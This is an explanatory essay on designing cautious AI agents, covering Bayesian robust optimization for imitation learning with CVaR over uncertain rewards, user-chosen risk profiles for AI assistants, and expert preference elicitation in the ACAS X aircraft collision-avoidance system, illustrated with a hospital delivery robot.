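A robot can stay within its designed limits and still pursue the wrong goal. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, address this risk by making the agent cautious about its interpretation of what people want.

Their method begins with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which produces a large sample of reward functions that could explain a demonstration, with the more plausible ones appearing more often. For any policy, the software calculates the average return under each of these reward functions. It then picks the policy that maximises

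λ × (mean of these averages) + (1 − λ) × (their CVaR)

People supply the demonstrations, and the designer chooses λ and the risk level. At λ = 1 the agent ignores uncertainty about the reward, and at λ = 0 it considers only the reward functions under which it would do worst.

This differs from CVaR over chance events because the agent averages over chance events before it looks at the worst cases. Suppose the hospital robot is unsure what a trip with a collision costs. It gives a 90% probability to 55 and a 10% probability to 1,055, so the mean is 155, as before. The corridor costs 6 on average if the true collision cost is 55, and 26 if it is 1,055. The average cost in the worst tenth of the possibilities is therefore 26.

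| What the robot knows about the cost of a collision | Average | CVaR over chance, α = 0.1 | CVaR over rewards, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is 155 | 8 | 35 | 8 |
| It is either 55 or 1,055, with a mean of 155 | 8 | 35 | 26 |

The long route scores 10 in every column. A robot that applies CVaR only to uncertainty about rewards avoids the corridor while it is unsure of the penalty for hitting somebody. Once it is certain that the penalty is 155, it takes the corridor at any α, although it still hits somebody on one trip in fifty. A robot that applies CVaR to chance outcomes, using the mean penalty, avoids the corridor in both cases. Caution that comes from uncertainty about rewards fades as people give the robot more information, so it can't replace caution about accidents.

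#### Tests on ambiguous instructions

Brown and colleagues illustrated the method with a factory that can replace ageing parts or leave them alone. Leaving them alone cost less on average but might be very expensive in old machines. The λ = 1 policy never replaced a part, while the λ = 0 policy always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in younger ones. Intermediate values of λ greatly improved the worst cases while reducing the average return only slightly.

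*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach to robots with continuous movements. One simulated robot had to use three comparisons between clips to learn to collect rubbish and stay out of a grey border. A simulated arm had to use five comparisons to learn to reach a target, but none of the clips showed it entering a red region that later sometimes lay in its way.

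| Method | Pieces of rubbish | Steps in the border | Steps at the target | Steps in the red region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious about rewards | 8.4 | 0.1 | 102.0 | 1.7 |
| Same rewards, averaged | 1.6 | 1.2 | 94.5 | 13.5 |
| CVaR over chance | 1.1 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 2.1 |

Caution made the rubbish robot more useful as well as safer. The clips had left it unclear whether people liked rubbish collection or just liked the robot to stay in the white area. Both had about the same value under the average of the plausible rewards, so a robot guided by that average had little reason to collect anything. But staying in the white area was bad under some of those rewards, so the cautious robot had to collect rubbish to do well under all of them.

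The fairest comparison is between the top two rows, because those agents used the same inferred rewards. The agent in the bottom row imitated the better clip from each pair and never saw the comparisons. Javed and colleagues report the rubbish robot's results at the best λ they tried, whereas a hospital would have to choose λ before it knew the results. Very low values can be a poor choice even for a cautious designer. In a navigation task, training at λ = 0 was unstable, and the resulting policy was worse than the λ = 0.2 policy both on average and in the worst cases.

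#### What this caution misses

There is no outer limit in this arrangement. Every action stays available, and Brown and colleagues state that the method doesn't guarantee safety.

Bad labels can therefore still send the robot into the corridor, especially if they all err in the same direction. Suppose the hospital's staff underrate injuries so consistently that every plausible cost of a trip with a collision is between 20 and 30. Even at 30, the corridor's average cost is only 5.5, so the robot takes it at any α or λ. The method protects people when limited information leaves the robot uncertain about the costs, but not when the robot is confident in a wrong estimate. Brown and colleagues note that a designer could combine the method with an inference method that tolerates a few bad demonstrations. Ni and Lai's defence against flipped labels treats uncertainty in the opposite way, by planning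 for the most favourable plausible reward.

The designer also has to list the features that might matter. The arm avoided the red region because "in the red region" was on its list and no clip had shown whether that was good or bad. A hospital robot with "hoses on the floor" on its list would probably avoid the oxygen hoses for the same reason. Without that feature, none of its possible reward functions could penalise hitting a hose.

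A very cautious agent can also fail to act, because nearly every action looks bad under some plausible reward function. Brown and colleagues give the example of a car that never merges onto a busy motorway. One remedy is to raise λ. Another is to score each policy by how much better or worse it does than the demonstrator. Copying the nurse then scores zero under every reward function, so a robot that can copy her always has an acceptable option, and refusing to deliver no longer looks safe.

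The choice of score can also change which risks the agent takes. Brown and colleagues demonstrated a path over white squares that avoided red ones, then asked what the agent should do from a part of the grid the demonstration hadn't covered. At λ = 0, the agent scored against the demonstrator avoided red squares. The agent scored only on its own return took a shortcut across a red square, because white squares might also carry a penalty and the detour crossed more of them.

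### A short list of approved settings

Designers can also fix the possible risk attitudes and use people's answers only to choose among them. For AI assistants, Clatterbuck and colleagues propose sorting users into five classes by their answer to a question on a 0-to-10 scale. For an international flight, a user who answers 0 or 1 gets an agent that plans to reach the airport six hours early. An answer from 4 to 6 means three hours early, and 9 or 10 means one hour.

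The developer then labels the available actions from extremely safe to extremely risky, using experts' judgments or data on possible outcomes. For example, the developer could give the safest label to the action that does best in its worst 5% of outcomes. The agent can later refine its travel plans by asking questions such as whether a layover was too long.

Starting from one general question is reasonable if people have a general attitude to risk. In the German research that Clatterbuck and colleagues cite, people's stated attitudes to risk in areas such as careers, health, driving and money correlated at about 0.5. A single common factor accounted for about 60% of the variation, so there is still plenty of room for adjustments within each area.

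Nobody has tested the whole system, and Clatterbuck and colleagues call for more research on it. They also note that some people might be happier with a profile that doesn't match their own attitude, as many passengers in Basu and colleagues' driving study were.

In the hospital, the approved settings might be α = 0.0003, 0.001 and 0.003. With the original costs, these allow at most one collision in 100,000, 30,000 and 10,000 trips, respectively. The highest setting is the outer limit, set by whoever approves the list. The adjustable language model that takes α as an input could work the same way if its developer restricted the values users may enter.

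A nurse who presses 10 by mistake can raise the tolerated collision rate at most tenfold. But the list limits only α, and the robot also needs a cost for each trip. If faulty labels give a trip with a collision a cost of 25 instead of 155, the boldest setting tolerates one collision in about 1,300 trips instead of one in 10,000. Later learning could also weaken the limit. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest moving users to another profile if their behaviour contradicts their answer, so the hospital would have to make sure that no user was moved to a profile outside the list.

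Unlike a shield, a list of profiles doesn't block actions. If builders close the long route, the robot compares the corridor with not delivering. The corridor's 2% collision rate is far above all three values of α, so the corridor scores 155 under every profile and the nurse's answer makes no difference. The robot uses the corridor only if the penalty that somebody set for a missed delivery is higher than 155.

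### Asking the aviation industry

Engineers have used people's preferences to tune a safety-critical system that aviation authorities later accepted. ACAS X is a family of systems that warn pilots of an imminent mid-air collision and tell them how to avoid it. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that ACAS X uses a table of penalties for each manoeuvre in each situation and picks the manoeuvre with the lowest expected penalty. It is therefore risk-neutral, and its caution comes from the size of the penalties. A collision carries a large penalty, and instructing the pilot or reversing an earlier instruction carries a smaller one. Without penalties for instructions, the system would issue so many that pilots might stop trusting it.

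In *Multi-Objective Optimization of Next-Generation Aircraft Collision Avoidance Software*, Lepird (2015) scored each design by a weighted sum of measures such as near-collisions and alerts, and inferred the weights by asking experts to compare designs. After each comparison, Lepird's software updated a probability distribution over the weights. It could then choose the next pair of designs to reduce the remaining uncertainty about them as much as possible.

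In a small trial with two measures, Lepird first guessed weights of 0.99 for near-collisions and 0.01 for alerts. The expert's comparisons implied weights of 0.51 and 0.49, so the guess was more cautious than the expert wanted. With the guessed weights, the search had concentrated on very safe designs that alerted pilots too often. The nearly equal weights don't mean that the expert thought an alert was as bad as a near-collision, because each weight applied to a score measured against its own target.

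For the full system, Lepird presented five designs to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), a European air traffic research project, potential manufacturers and pilots' associations. Their comparisons changed the weights on twelve measures, and the next round of designs did better on the three measures these groups had wanted to improve. Lepird warns that the new search continued from where the previous one stopped, so some of the improvement would probably have happened anyway.

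An outsider cannot judge the balance they chose, because Lepird withheld the names of the twelve measures to avoid "putting our sponsor's priorities on public trial". The consultation gave the weights some legitimacy within the industry, but a passenger cannot tell from the published table how much weight safety received.

In simulation, Lepird's method was little harmed when an expert sometimes gave inconsistent answers. It kept improving its estimate of the weights, while an older method stopped improving early. As with the nurses' labels, though, the method wouldn't correct a bias that all the experts shared.

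The experts' answers also did not directly determine the final limits. Katz and colleagues describe how committees of regulators, manufacturers, operators, and pilots' and air traffic controllers' unions agree on performance standards, which aviation authorities then use to approve equipment. Designers also program the system to add costs during flight that don't come from the optimised table. For example, the system discourages descents close to the ground. If two equipped aircraft meet and one sends the message "Do Not Climb", a very large cost stops the other aircraft's system from advising a climb.

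In a simplified version of ACAS X that Katz and colleagues describe, the system gives no instruction if a collision is imminent and neither climbing nor descending would prevent it. An instruction would add a penalty without avoiding the larger penalty for the collision. The hospital robot could likewise fail to brake just before a collision. If its designers give every collision the same penalty, however fast the impact, braking would not reduce that penalty once the robot can no longer stop in time.
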